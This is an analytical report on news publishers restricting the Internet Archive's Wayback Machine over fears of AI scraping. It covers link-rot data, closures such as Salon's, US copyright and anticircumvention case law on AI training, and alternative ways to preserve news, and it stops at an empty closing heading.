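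The Archive's coverage looks better across Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses, which adds news, government and Wikipedia reference links. Of all these addresses, 26% were dead, with 16% of the total having a copy in the Wayback Machine and 10% having none there. But these figures probably overstate the Archive's coverage of recent years, because it has recently been taking in Common Crawl's files, the source of much of Pew's sample. Pages that Pew drew from Common Crawl should also survive in Common Crawl's bulk files, though few readers looking for one old story would know how to search them.

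The pages that news stories link to may be even better preserved. Alam's team collected 88,000 outside links from New York Times pages published in 2013. About 40% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of nearly all the missing pages, leaving only 2% of all the links dead with no copy there. Alam advises treating this number with caution. His team found the Times pages in the Wayback Machine, and the Archive is more likely to have saved a page if it has also saved a page that links to it.

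Alam calls a page "endangered" if it still works but no web archive has a copy. About 18% of Pew's addresses were endangered, counting only copies in the Wayback Machine. When a newspaper hard-blocks the Archive's crawlers, most of the stories it publishes afterward become endangered too.

### Salon, and what a block would have changed

On 5 November 2026 Salon, one of the first magazines to publish on the web, announced that it was closing after 31 years (Salon, 2026). In the Associated Press report *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse*, Anthony (2026) described the news as a surprise and noted that Salon hadn't said what would happen to its stories. More than three weeks later, it was still unclear how long they would stay online (*Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine*, 2026).

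Readers can find more than 250,000 Salon articles in the Wayback Machine, according to the Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* (2026). The Archive saved them over nearly three decades, during which the magazine used three web addresses. The Archive has now built an experimental tool, Salon Explorer, that lets readers sort the articles by writer and year and search their text. The Guardian, by contrast, had the Archive make its articles harder to find.

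If Salon had hard-blocked the Archive's crawlers on 1 January 2026, the Wayback Machine would still have the older snapshots but few stories from the magazine's last ten months. If Salon published at an even pace, 250,000 articles over 31 years is about 8,000 a year, so the gap would be nearly 7,000 articles. A robots.txt entry might have had the same effect or none, depending on whether the Archive still follows such entries. An exclusion would have hidden all 250,000 articles, and once the company was gone, it might have been hard to find anyone with authority to lift it.

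Salon could have removed its block after announcing the closure and let the Archive catch up, but somebody would have had to think of this during the shutdown, when the people who run the website may already have lost their jobs. There may also be no time. The Messenger, a news startup, closed after eight months. According to MuckRock, a US nonprofit that helps people obtain public records, hundreds of articles disappeared from the website, leaving only the site's name and a contact address, and the Wayback Machine has only some of the stories.

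If salon.com stays online, readers could still find the 7,000 articles missing from the archive there. A block causes a loss only when the original disappears, which may happen many years after everyone at the company has forgotten the block.

### Local papers

Local newspapers in the US close every week. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025), a report from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, found that almost 40% of them, close to 3,500 papers, had vanished in two decades. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports another 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026. Around 5,400 papers remain, and 238 counties have no local news source.

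Medill tracks whether papers still publish, not what happened to their stories, so the 40% doesn't measure how much local news has disappeared from the web. Medill's total includes papers that merged with a neighbour, whose old stories may have moved to the new paper's site. Some of the lost weeklies probably never put much online.

The papers that close also tend not to be the ones that restrict the Archive, since small independent weeklies are more likely to close and less likely to have blocked any crawlers. Only a tenth of the papers that disappeared in the year before Metzger's report had belonged to one of the ten largest companies, whereas big chains own most of the sites in Nieman Lab's count.

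McClatchy and USA Today Co. both restrict the Internet Archive, and both made severe cuts at some of their dailies in late summer 2026. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told the Local News Initiative that city newspapers controlled by financial firms "are headed out of business". If he is right, the next closures will include papers whose most recent years are missing from the Wayback Machine.

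### What people use old pages for

The blogger who showed how heavily The New York Times had reworked its 2016 article about Bernie Sanders needed a snapshot from before the changes as well as the later text. If the Times had been blocking the Archive's crawlers then, as it does now, the original wording would have survived only in the paper's own systems and in any copies readers had kept. A reader's copy is weaker evidence because nobody else can confirm that its owner hasn't altered it, as *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* points out.

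Reporters also use archived snapshots to check the institutions they cover. After the freelance journalist Brishti Basu wrote about misleading statements in a Vancouver police press release, the police changed the release and accused Basu of falsifying information. A snapshot of the original wording settled the dispute, according to Basu's account in a set of testimonials that Fight for the Future published.

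USA Today's reporters used the Wayback Machine in 2026 to report on immigration detention, although their own company restricts the Archive's access to its papers. Glenn Kessler, The Washington Post's former fact checker, told Fight for the Future that after the Trump administration closed the US aid agency USAID and took down its website, he could examine the administration's claims about the agency only with reports and data that the Archive had saved. Bozorgmehr Sharafedin described how Reuters used the Archive in 2022 to uncover a defunct online system that the CIA had used to communicate with informants in Iran.

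Kessler needed snapshots of a government website, which newspapers' blocks don't affect. So a newspaper can block the Archive and still use it without making its own reporters' work harder, as long as the institutions they cover don't block it too. This seems unfair to the Archive. It also means that many of the testimonials are good evidence that the Wayback Machine is useful, but we can't learn much from them about what is lost when news sites block it.

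The blocks matter much more to people who work from old news stories. B.J. Mendelson edits The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter that covers a part of New York State that has little other local news. In a petition that Deck and Tameez quote, Mendelson wrote of relying heavily on old articles from "now deceased, or zombie-fied, media outlets" and said the work would be incredibly difficult without the Archive. Steve Rhodes, a former online editor of the now-closed San Francisco Bay Guardian, said many of its online-only stories now exist only in the Wayback Machine.

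If the small daily that covered the landfill vote closes in 2035, a reporter who wants to know what the county promised the neighbours will be in Mendelson's position. The Wayback Machine will probably have the story about the vote but few or none of the follow-ups published after the block, which a reporter would check for broken promises.

Publishers sometimes need the copies too. In a podcast remark that the Internet Archive quotes, Mark Graham recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times telling him that the paper had used material from the Wayback Machine "that we can't even find in our own archives". The story is second-hand and Graham has an interest in telling it, but it's easy to believe of a large organisation that has been publishing online for thirty years.

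Wikipedia depends on saved news because readers can check a statement only if they can open the page it cites. Chapekis and colleagues found that 11% of the reference links in a sample of 50,000 English-language articles were dead. The Internet Archive says that volunteers and software, with help from the Wayback Machine, have repaired more than 30 million broken links to pages of all kinds on hundreds of wikis. Archive staff put the figure for news alone at nearly 5 million articles, according to Fight for the Future's *100+ Journalists Applaud the Internet Archive's Role In Preserving the Public Record* (2026). Newsjunkie reports that these citations appear on Wikipedia in 249 languages and that courts have accepted saved pages as evidence. If a newspaper blocks the Archive and one of its stories later goes offline, a Wikipedia editor or a lawyer may have no snapshot to use instead.

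### The letter and the petition

In April 2026, more than 100 journalists signed a letter thanking the Archive for preserving their profession's work, and by June it had 275 signatures. Two of the journalists, along with members of Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, presented the letter to Archive staff at a Wikipedia conference. The letter praises the Wayback Machine but doesn't ask publishers to adopt any particular policy.

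A separate public petition, signed by more than 20,000 people, calls on the leaders of The Atlantic, The New York Times and USA Today to let the Wayback Machine keep saving their stories. Fight for the Future (2026) argues in the petition that an independent copy helps a newspaper resist pressure to remove stories that threaten powerful people. This is a good argument, since there is less point in pressuring an editor to delete a story that will remain readable elsewhere. But it works only if the newspaper can't also be pressured into requesting an exclusion from the archive.

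The signatures show that a few hundred working journalists value the Wayback Machine enough to say so publicly, and that many other people agree. They don't show what share of journalists hold this view, because the signatories were self-selected. The Internet Archive also encouraged its own readers to sign the petition in *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine*.

The campaign's signatures don't measure how many stories are missing. Older snapshots survive a block, and probably an exclusion too, but the campaign sometimes writes as though everything were missing. Fight for the Future, for example, said that the publishers had "ended 30 years of journalism preservation".

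### Gaps that publishers didn't cause

The steepest known fall in snapshots of news sites, an 87% drop across 100 homepages, came from the Archive's own operations. Deck and Tameez reported the drop in October 2025, and Graham attributed it to a breakdown in some archiving projects. The Wayback Machine had 34,524 snapshots of CNN's homepage from January to mid-May 2025, but only 1,903 from the following months, according to Mashable (2025). The Kyiv Post, an English-language Ukrainian paper, went from an average of 85 snapshots a day to one, according to Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown"*.

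The Archive's explanation is believable. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* points out that the gaps also affected government websites, and newspapers' fears about AI can't explain those gaps. Graham also told Nieman Lab that some of the missing snapshots existed but hadn't yet been indexed, so the final loss may be smaller than 87%.

One snapshot of a homepage preserves many of the day's main headlines, so an 87% drop in snapshots doesn't mean that 87% of the record is gone. Having 85 snapshots would also show how the coverage changed from hour to hour. The losses are more serious on days with no snapshot at all. The Wayback Machine has no snapshot of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day President Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland.

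The Archive also misses pages for more ordinary reasons. In the Internet Archive's post, Alam lists causes including limited resources, paywalls, login screens, pages that rely heavily on JavaScript, and pages that crawlers discover too late. He also lists bot blocking but doesn't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many snapshots the Archive has lost to publishers' blocks. A researcher could list a newspaper's new stories from its sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, and check what share of them reached the Wayback Machine before and after the block began. Comparing the result with similar newspapers that had no block would show how much of any fall came from problems at the Archive itself. The Archive could do this best, because it knows which servers block its crawlers.

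The link rot studies allow a rough guess in the meantime. If the stories a newspaper publishes after blocking the Archive disappear as fast as Pew's pages from 2013, 380 of every 1,000 will be gone from the paper's site after ten years. Readers would lose about 145 of those because of the block if the Archive would have saved the same share as it did of Pew's dead pages. They would lose about 360 if it would have saved as large a share as it did of the dead links from the Times. Both figures assume that news stories vanish at the same rate as other pages and that no other collection has copies. If the newspaper closes and its site goes offline, all 1,000 stories disappear, and between 380 and 950 of them would be lost because of the block.

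## What does the law allow the Archive, publishers and AI companies to do?

Under US law, a publisher may refuse the Archive's crawler. The Archive can probably copy and show many of the news pages it reaches, but no court has settled this. A lawsuit over whether AI companies may train on news without permission was still undecided in early November 2026.

### May the Archive copy and show a news story?

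The newspaper owns the copyright in the wording of its landfill story, but not in the facts. Anyone who copies the whole page and shows it to the public normally needs permission. Legal deposit laws in some countries give national libraries the right to copy websites, but the Archive is a private nonprofit and relies on fair use.

US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its value or market. Purpose includes whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work. In an early AI case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the trial judge treated the effect on the market as most important and the purpose as next, according to Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling, a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*.

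The fair use factors are mixed for a snapshot of the landfill story. The Archive keeps the story as a record of what the paper published that day and doesn't sell it. But a reader may open the snapshot just to read the story, which the newspaper also offers. The story is factual and already public, which helps the Archive a little. The Archive copies every word, but it has to do so to preserve the page.

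An archived copy's effect on the market depends on the story's age and whether the paper charges for it. A free copy of a subscriber-only story could cost the paper a sale if it appears within hours of publication. A copy of a free story that the paper deleted years ago costs the paper nothing, unless it could have sold that story to an AI company. The trial judge in Ross counted lost AI training licences as a possible harm, and Klehr Harrison considers that ruling very useful to copyright owners. A publisher suing the Archive could argue that free snapshots lower the price of a licence, but it would need better evidence that AI companies use the snapshots than anyone has published.

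EFF treats the legality of web archiving as settled. It says an archive works on the same principle as a search engine, and courts have already allowed Google to copy entire books to make them searchable. That comparison supports copying pages more strongly than displaying them, because Google Books showed only short extracts of books in copyright, while the Wayback Machine shows the whole page.

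EFF's essay doesn't mention Hachette v. Internet Archive, which the Archive lost on appeal in September 2024. Four book publishers sued the Archive for scanning printed books and lending out the scans. The Archive argued that this was fair use because it normally lent no more copies at once than it and its partner libraries owned in print. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that the lending was non-commercial, but held that the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' books and competed with them.

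After Hachette, the Archive can't assume that being a nonprofit library will protect it when it gives readers a whole work. A court could still treat web pages differently, because the publishers in Hachette were selling ebook licences to libraries, whereas many news pages are free when the Archive copies them and gone a few years later. The Archive's legal position is therefore stronger for pages that have disappeared than for paywalled stories published the same day.

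Some older rulings about search engines fit the Wayback Machine better than either book case. Kendra Albert, the technology lawyer, said on the Internet Archive's podcast that US courts in the early 2000s found it fair for Google to keep cached copies of entire web pages. In one case, Field v. Google (2006), the court also found that the site's owner had implicitly permitted the copying, because he knew of a simple setting that would have prevented it and didn't use it. A newspaper that disallows archive.org_bot has clearly refused permission, so the Archive would have to rely on fair use alone.

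No US court appears to have decided whether the Wayback Machine's own copying is fair use. The nearest decision is Healthcare Advocates v. Harding (2007), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania found that a law firm had made fair use of old web pages it viewed and printed from the Wayback Machine to defend a client. Albert thinks archives have strong fair use arguments, but notes that the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question and that there has been little litigation. Albert thinks this is partly because archives behave well and respond when site owners ask them to remove something. The exclusions that hide old news stories may therefore also protect the Archive from a lawsuit it could lose.

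### May a publisher turn the crawler away?

A newspaper can refuse to supply its pages to the Archive even if the Archive's copying is fair use. Fair use is a defence for someone who has copied a work, and doesn't oblige the owner to provide a copy. No general rule of US law requires a website to serve pages to every program that requests them.

What a publisher can do about a crawler that ignores the refusal is less clear. The publisher may be able to sue under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and PCMag, accused OpenAI of violating this section by ignoring robots.txt.

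Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. It was the first such ruling in an AI copyright case, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, on Barry Sookman's blog. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign on an open lawn, and wrote that a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request". Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) agrees with him.

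Ignoring robots.txt may still be unlawful in some cases. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the decision covers only section 1201 and leaves the most important questions about the file unanswered. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* names breach of contract as the other main theory. That claim is hard to win when the crawler's operator never agreed to any terms. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, a court rejected a contract claim in Meta v. Bright Data because the scraper had collected the pages without logging in.

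European Union copyright law lets publishers use a machine-readable notice to opt out of commercial text and data mining, so a robots.txt entry may carry more legal weight for El País or Le Monde than for a US paper.

Stein's reasoning would presumably also protect the Archive if it still saves a newspaper's pages against the site's robots.txt request. But the newspaper could still sue over the copy itself, and the court would then decide whether the copy was fair use.

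Hard blocks have a better legal footing because a crawler has to do something to get past them. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes two 2026 rulings in which judges let claims proceed on a similar argument about YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier on its videos. Neither judge decided whether the defendants had broken the law. Chambers also notes that this part of section 1201 covers measures that control access to a work, not measures that only prevent copying.

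The ruling most relevant to proxy scraping came in Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, the company that scrapes Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which uses puzzles and browser checks to keep out bots. Reddit said that SerpApi had bypassed this Google system to take Reddit content. Internetcases reports that the court let Reddit's main claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that a copyright holder need not have approved the particular barrier, only the general use of measures to control access. Reddit's agreement with Google, which required protection against unauthorised access, helped its case.

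According to the law firm Vondran Legal, a federal court in California dismissed Google's DMCA claims against SerpApi, partly because Google hadn't shown that the owners of the copyrighted images in its results had authorised it to protect those images.

If an AI company disguised its bots to get past the Archive's limits and copied a year of a newspaper's landfill stories, the newspaper might be able to sue the company for evading the Archive's defences, under the reasoning in Reddit's case. Its case would be stronger if the Archive had promised it to keep out bulk users. A publisher with an arrangement like The Guardian's might be able to show such a promise, depending on the terms. A publisher that has only blocked the Archive would find that harder, even though the Archive may still hold years of its stories. The Reddit ruling is only preliminary, though, and another court may disagree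 with it.

Tougher rules against getting around barriers would also apply to archivists. Albert warns that researchers and archives use much the same tools as commercial scrapers, and that judges give a scraper's purpose much less weight in access cases than in fair use cases. If the Archive disguised its crawler to get past The New York Times's hard block, its good intentions might not help it much. For this reason, Albert considers fair use the easier of the Archive's two legal problems.

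### May AI companies train on news?

The most important case for newspapers is The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Judge Stein is hearing it together with lawsuits by the Alden papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. In March 2025 he narrowed the newspapers' claims but let the main ones go ahead (OPB, 2025, *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). In August 2026 he refused to let the Times and the regional papers add broader claims about Microsoft's part in training OpenAI's models (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*).

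On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, which would decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million copied articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both counts could be right, because a model can learn from millions of articles and rarely repeat one. Stein has to decide how much the copying matters when the articles seldom reappear in chats.

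OpenAI argues that training is transformative and that ChatGPT's answers don't replace the Times's journalism. The Times replies that the companies copied its work to build commercial substitutes (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in an internal message that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". The message is about AI products in general, so it doesn't prove that ChatGPT took readers from the Times, but it may help the Times by making OpenAI's denial less convincing.

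According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers say in a reply filed on 23 October that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to generalise. The publishers also deny that they gave implied permission by putting stories online. They argue that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, their lawsuits and their blocking of bots.

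Publishers use blocks as evidence in court. Blocks on AI companies' own crawlers are the most useful. A block on the Archive is weaker evidence that a publisher objected to AI training, especially if the block began in 2025, years after the training that led to the lawsuit.

The US government supports OpenAI. In a brief from early September, the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use would hold back "creative and scientific progress". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI later published extracts from this and 19 other supportive briefs. The selection leaves out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

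Stein had not ruled when Rijo wrote on 2 November. Three days later, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the general question as unsettled. A trial could follow in 2027, and the losing side would probably appeal to the New York appeals court that decided Hachette.

### The other training rulings

Other US courts have ruled both for and against AI companies. Two federal judges in California decided cases about books in June 2025. In one, Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but building a general library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to a LexisNexis report.

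In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge also ruled for the AI company but was much less sympathetic to training in general. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, says that in the judge's view such training is usually not fair use, and blames the authors' loss on poor lawyering. Both judges limited their decisions to the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. OpenAI cites the two cases, but the Times says they don't apply because those authors hadn't shown that AI answers competed with their books.

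The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had trained a search engine for lawyers on about 25,000 practice questions with answers. Its contractors based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for the legal database Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a ruling that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use.

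Ross showed its customers passages from court opinions, which are free for anyone to use, but never the headnotes. The court decided that this made little difference because both products helped people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" and rejected convenience as an excuse for using headnotes to write questions. The Times can similarly argue that ChatGPT and a newspaper both tell people the news, and that OpenAI didn't need the paper's articles.

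The Ross ruling is still a limited guide to the Times case. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system didn't create new text. Ross also openly set out to compete with Westlaw, while ChatGPT does many things that no newspaper does. The Times case is also before a judge in New York, who doesn't have to follow an appeals court in Philadelphia.

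The Internet Archive joined EFF and several library groups in a brief supporting Ross, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. That makes sense for a library, because a narrow view of fair use could hurt archives as well as AI companies. But publishers that already distrust the Archive may not like that it sided with an AI company in a case about training.

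### How a ruling would change the case for blocking

If the courts decide that AI companies need permission to train on news, the companies will need it whether they copy the landfill story from the newspaper's site or from the Wayback Machine. That seems to remove the main reason for blocking the Archive.

In the invented licensing example, copying a $5 million archive from the Wayback Machine cost an AI company $1.5 million, made up of $1 million in lawsuit risk and $500,000 in engineers' time. If a ruling for publishers raised the lawsuit risk to $4 million, copying would cost $4.5 million, and removing the snapshots from view could add at most $500,000 to the price of a licence. After a ruling for fair use, the lawsuit risk might fall to almost nothing. Copying would then cost about $500,000, and removing the snapshots could add up to $4.5 million to the licence price, provided the AI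 company had no other cheap source.

The risk of a lawsuit rises only if publishers can catch companies that copy from the Archive. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its training data, and a dataset that records each page's source would list web.archive.org. The Times can afford to sue to find out, but a small daily probably can't. Unless the small daily registered its stories with the US Copyright Office in time, it also generally can't claim statutory damages, which US law normally sets at $750 or more for each work. If the 10.8 million articles in the Times case all counted separately, that minimum would come to $8.1 billion. A small paper without registered stories would pose a much weaker legal threat, so it might still prefer to block the Archive even after a ruling in publishers' favour.

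If courts ruled for fair use, technical barriers would become publishers' main protection. Publishers could still sue companies that broke through those barriers if other courts follow the Reddit decision, because section 1201 is separate from ordinary copyright infringement. But a fair use ruling would also make it safer to use Common Crawl and other existing copies, so a publisher would gain little by restricting the Archive alone.

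Stein could also adopt Wikimedia's distinction and allow AI companies to train on web pages but not to reproduce them in answers. Publishers could then charge for the use of today's news in chatbots, but they would have no legal right to payment for training on their old stories. Those that hope to sell their archives would therefore have more reason to restrict the Wayback Machine.

Alsup's decision in Bartz treated the pirated library separately from the training, so a publisher might argue that fair use doesn't cover an AI company's use of snapshots it got by evading the Archive's defences, or snapshots the Archive had no right to make. No court has ruled on either argument, and a publisher making the second would have to challenge the legality of the Wayback Machine.

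## Can news be preserved without opening it to AI companies?

Archives can keep news where AI companies can't easily copy it, but doing so usually makes it harder for the public to read. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, told Deck and Tameez that there may be "some workarounds" for now, but that blocking the Archive's crawlers weakens a vital link to primary sources in the long run.

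The main alternatives differ in who controls the copy and who can read it:

| Option | Who holds the copy | Who can read it, and when | Can the publisher alter or withdraw it? | Exposure to scraping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian's arrangement | The Internet Archive | Perhaps anyone with the exact address, within hours | Can't alter it, but can ask for exclusion | Moderate |
| Opening after a fixed delay | An archive | Anyone, after the delay | Depends on the agreement | Low until it opens |
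| Opening when the original disappears | An archive | Anyone, once the page is gone | Depends on the agreement | Low while the original is online |
| Publisher's own archive | The publisher | Whoever the publisher lets in | Yes | Depends on the publisher's defences |
| Commercial database | A database company | Subscribers and many library users | Can often withdraw it | Low, unless the company licenses it to AI developers |
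| UK legal deposit | Six libraries | Visitors to those libraries, after at least a week | Not normally, but can ask for a delay | Very low |

### Partial restriction

The Guardian's arrangement, which removes its articles from the Archive's APIs and listings, changes the least. The Archive still makes an independent copy, so the newspaper can't secretly alter the record of what it published.

How well the arrangement works depends on whether a saved article still opens for someone who has its address, which public accounts don't make clear. The paper's landing pages stay in the Wayback Machine and consist mostly of links to articles. If the articles open, a reader can reach them by clicking headlines on a saved homepage. A program could do the same thousands of times, which is slower than getting a ready-made list but not difficult. If the articles don't open, the arrangement blocks readers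 as well as scrapers.

It also may not satisfy the most worried publishers. The New York Times still blocks the Archive's crawlers even though the Archive no longer lists its addresses.

### Collecting now and opening later

An archive could copy each story on the day it appears and keep the copy closed for a while. The Library of Congress, the US national library, generally waits a year before opening its archived websites to the public.

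A delay like this would solve most of the paywall problem, but it would do much less for a publisher that hopes to sell its old stories for AI training. If the landfill story from January 2025 opened in January 2026, an AI company could copy it then. Delay alone would protect the sale of old stories only if the archive kept them closed for as long as anyone might pay for them. US copyright in staff-written news stories lasts 95 years from publication, so the strictest version of this rule would keep the landfill story closed until 2121.

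A more promising rule is to open a copy only when the original disappears. Academic publishing already has an archive that works this way, CLOCKSS, which libraries and publishers run together. It keeps journals closed and releases them if no publisher still offers them.

Suppose the small daily paper agreed to this for 1,000 stories, and they disappeared as fast as the pages from 2013 that Pew tested. After ten years, about 380 would be gone from the paper's site, and the archive would open its copies of those. It would keep the other 620 closed, so AI companies couldn't get them there, but people could still read them on the paper's site.

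The rule has some problems. Somebody would have to check that a missing story hasn't just moved to a new address. Editors sometimes take a story down deliberately, for instance to protect a person's privacy, and they wouldn't want its removal to make the archived copy public. The newspaper would also have to let the archive's crawler in and trust the archive to keep the copies closed.

Closed copies also don't help anyone who wants to see how a newspaper has changed a story that is still online. Kendra Albert thinks the automated account that tracks changes to New York Times headlines uses the paper's own feed, so it could probably keep running. Checking for changes in article text is harder without saved copies. An archive could partly solve this by showing only the sentences that changed, which would be of little use as training data.

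Perma.cc, an archiving service that Albert helped to found, preserves web pages that scholarly articles and court filings cite. If a site's settings disallow public archiving, Perma.cc makes the copy private. Private copies are useful for a lawyer who needs to prove what a page contained, but they exist only for pages that somebody thought to save.

### Publishers' own archives and commercial databases

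A publisher that trusts nobody else with its stories can preserve them itself. Most have put little effort into this. A 2019 study by the Reynolds Journalism Institute found that the majority of news outlets hadn't considered even basic strategies for preserving their digital content, according to IRE's *Today’s News for Tomorrow*. (IRE, or Investigative Reporters and Editors, is a US journalists' association.)

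AI may give publishers a better reason to look after old stories. Lau's *AI breathes new life into digital archives* describes how AI tools help newsrooms find and reuse decades of their own reporting. A newspaper that uses its archive every day is more likely to notice when part of it goes missing.

But a publisher's own archive is least reliable when the publisher is in trouble. On the Internet Archive's podcast, Mark Graham gave the example of Apple Daily and Stand News, two Hong Kong news organisations that shut down under political pressure. He said people can now read their work only in the Wayback Machine. This is slightly exaggerated, because volunteers also saved copies of Apple Daily, but those copies were independent of the publisher too. The Archive also works with Bard College and the writers' organisation PEN America on the Russian Independent Media Archive, which preserves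 the work of Russian-language journalists in exile.

Graham's rule is "never trust a publisher to do the job of a library," and he was talking partly about governments. When the US State Department said it would remove its older social media posts, the Archive rushed to save more than two million of them, and staff watched accounts disappear as they worked.

Commercial databases such as LexisNexis are more durable because they keep running when a newspaper closes. They also keep out most scrapers by requiring a login. But they mainly store text, so they often lose the photographs and layout, and their holdings depend on contracts. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled in New York Times v. Tasini that publishers needed freelancers' permission to put their articles in such databases. In response, the Times said it would remove about 115,000 articles.

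### Libraries that collect by law

Since 2013, the UK's legal deposit law, which requires publishers to supply copies of their work to national libraries, has also covered websites. Six libraries, including the British Library, may copy websites published in the UK without asking permission. If a newspaper keeps its stories behind a login, the libraries can require it, with a month's notice, to let their crawler in.

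In return, the rules strictly limit access. The libraries must wait at least seven days before showing anyone a copy. People can read it only on the libraries' premises, and each library may show a given item to only one reader at a time. Readers can't take a digital copy away. If a publisher can show that access would unreasonably harm its interests, it can ask for a delay of up to three years, and later for another.

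Of the options in the table, legal deposit best protects publishers without letting them decide what survives. AI companies can't scrape articles that are available only in library reading rooms, and a British newspaper can't normally withdraw a story because it has become embarrassing. The same rules cover the Guardian, so the libraries should hold many of its articles that are now hard to find in the Wayback Machine.

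It serves most readers poorly, though. A reporter in Cornwall who wanted to check one deleted paragraph might have to spend a day travelling. Relying on a few institutions is also risky. A cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 took the UK's web archive offline for more than a year.

The US has no equivalent system for news websites. Its copyright law requires publishers to deposit copies of many works with the Library of Congress, but works published only online are generally exempt unless the Library demands them. Congress might also have trouble passing a British-style law. In Valancourt Books v. Garland (2023), a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't demand printed copies of a small publisher's books under threat of fines, because this took the publisher's property without compensation. A newspaper fighting such a law would surely cite the case, although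 it didn't involve crawlers that copy websites.

The Library of Congress archives websites, but it chooses which ones, notifies their owners, and in some cases asks for permission. In October 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that one of the Library's librarians was testing automated ways to describe nearly 13,000 live websites and make them easier to find. This work is useful for the selected sites, but it doesn't give the Library power to copy a newspaper that refuses.

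### Today's News for Tomorrow

The Internet Archive runs a voluntary programme to preserve local news, Today's News for Tomorrow, with IRE and the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation. Press Forward, a US initiative that funds local news, is supporting it with a two-year grant of $1 million. The programme aims to provide training, preservation services and infrastructure for 300 newsrooms, which Poynter Institute (2025) expected to take through the end of 2027. The grant comes to about $3,300 per newsroom, which is enough to teach a small staff to archive its site but not to pay anyone to do it for long.

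Internet Archive (2026) announced the first group, made up of digital publications, in February. The announcement lists 34 names, but one of them, The Oaklandside, is part of Cityside, which is also listed. Members get access to the Archive's tools and share their public material through a common portal for local news. The Archive planned later groups for print newspapers, public media and independent journalists.

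Graham said on the podcast in May that the programme was providing free archiving to more than 300 local newsrooms, but that was the target rather than the number taking part. A later Internet Archive post gives the figure as "up to 300".

Most of the first members are small local outlets, and many are nonprofits that don't charge readers. They have much more to lose from a failed website than from copied stories. The programme solves a problem for them, but it offers little to a chain worried about AI. A shared public portal makes stories easier for readers to find, and probably for scrapers too.

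One member, WIRED, is connected to a chain that restricts the Archive. Its publisher, Condé Nast, shares a parent company with Advance Local, one of the five big chains in Nieman Lab's May count. Sister companies can set different policies, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict. Even a newspaper whose own chain disallows the Archive in robots.txt could in principle take part. Archive-It lets its users override robots.txt, so the newsroom could still save its own site. If the chain also used a hard block, someone would have to exempt the crawler.

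In June 2026 the programme brought journalists, librarians and archivists together for a summit near Washington. Library Innovation Lab's *Local News as Public Data* (2026), a speech given there, argues that newspapers have always provided a public record for future readers, and that many editors knew this two hundred years ago.

The summit's discussion groups wanted newsrooms and archives to act now, because waiting for perfect standards would mean losing more stories. More than one group proposed fellowships to place archivists in newsrooms. Several thought that making an archive free and easy to find tends to benefit the newsroom directly. That may be true for a paper that wants readers and donations, but a publisher negotiating a large AI licence believes the opposite, and the summit's published summary gives no figures that would persuade it otherwise.

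### Can a site admit archivists and refuse AI training?

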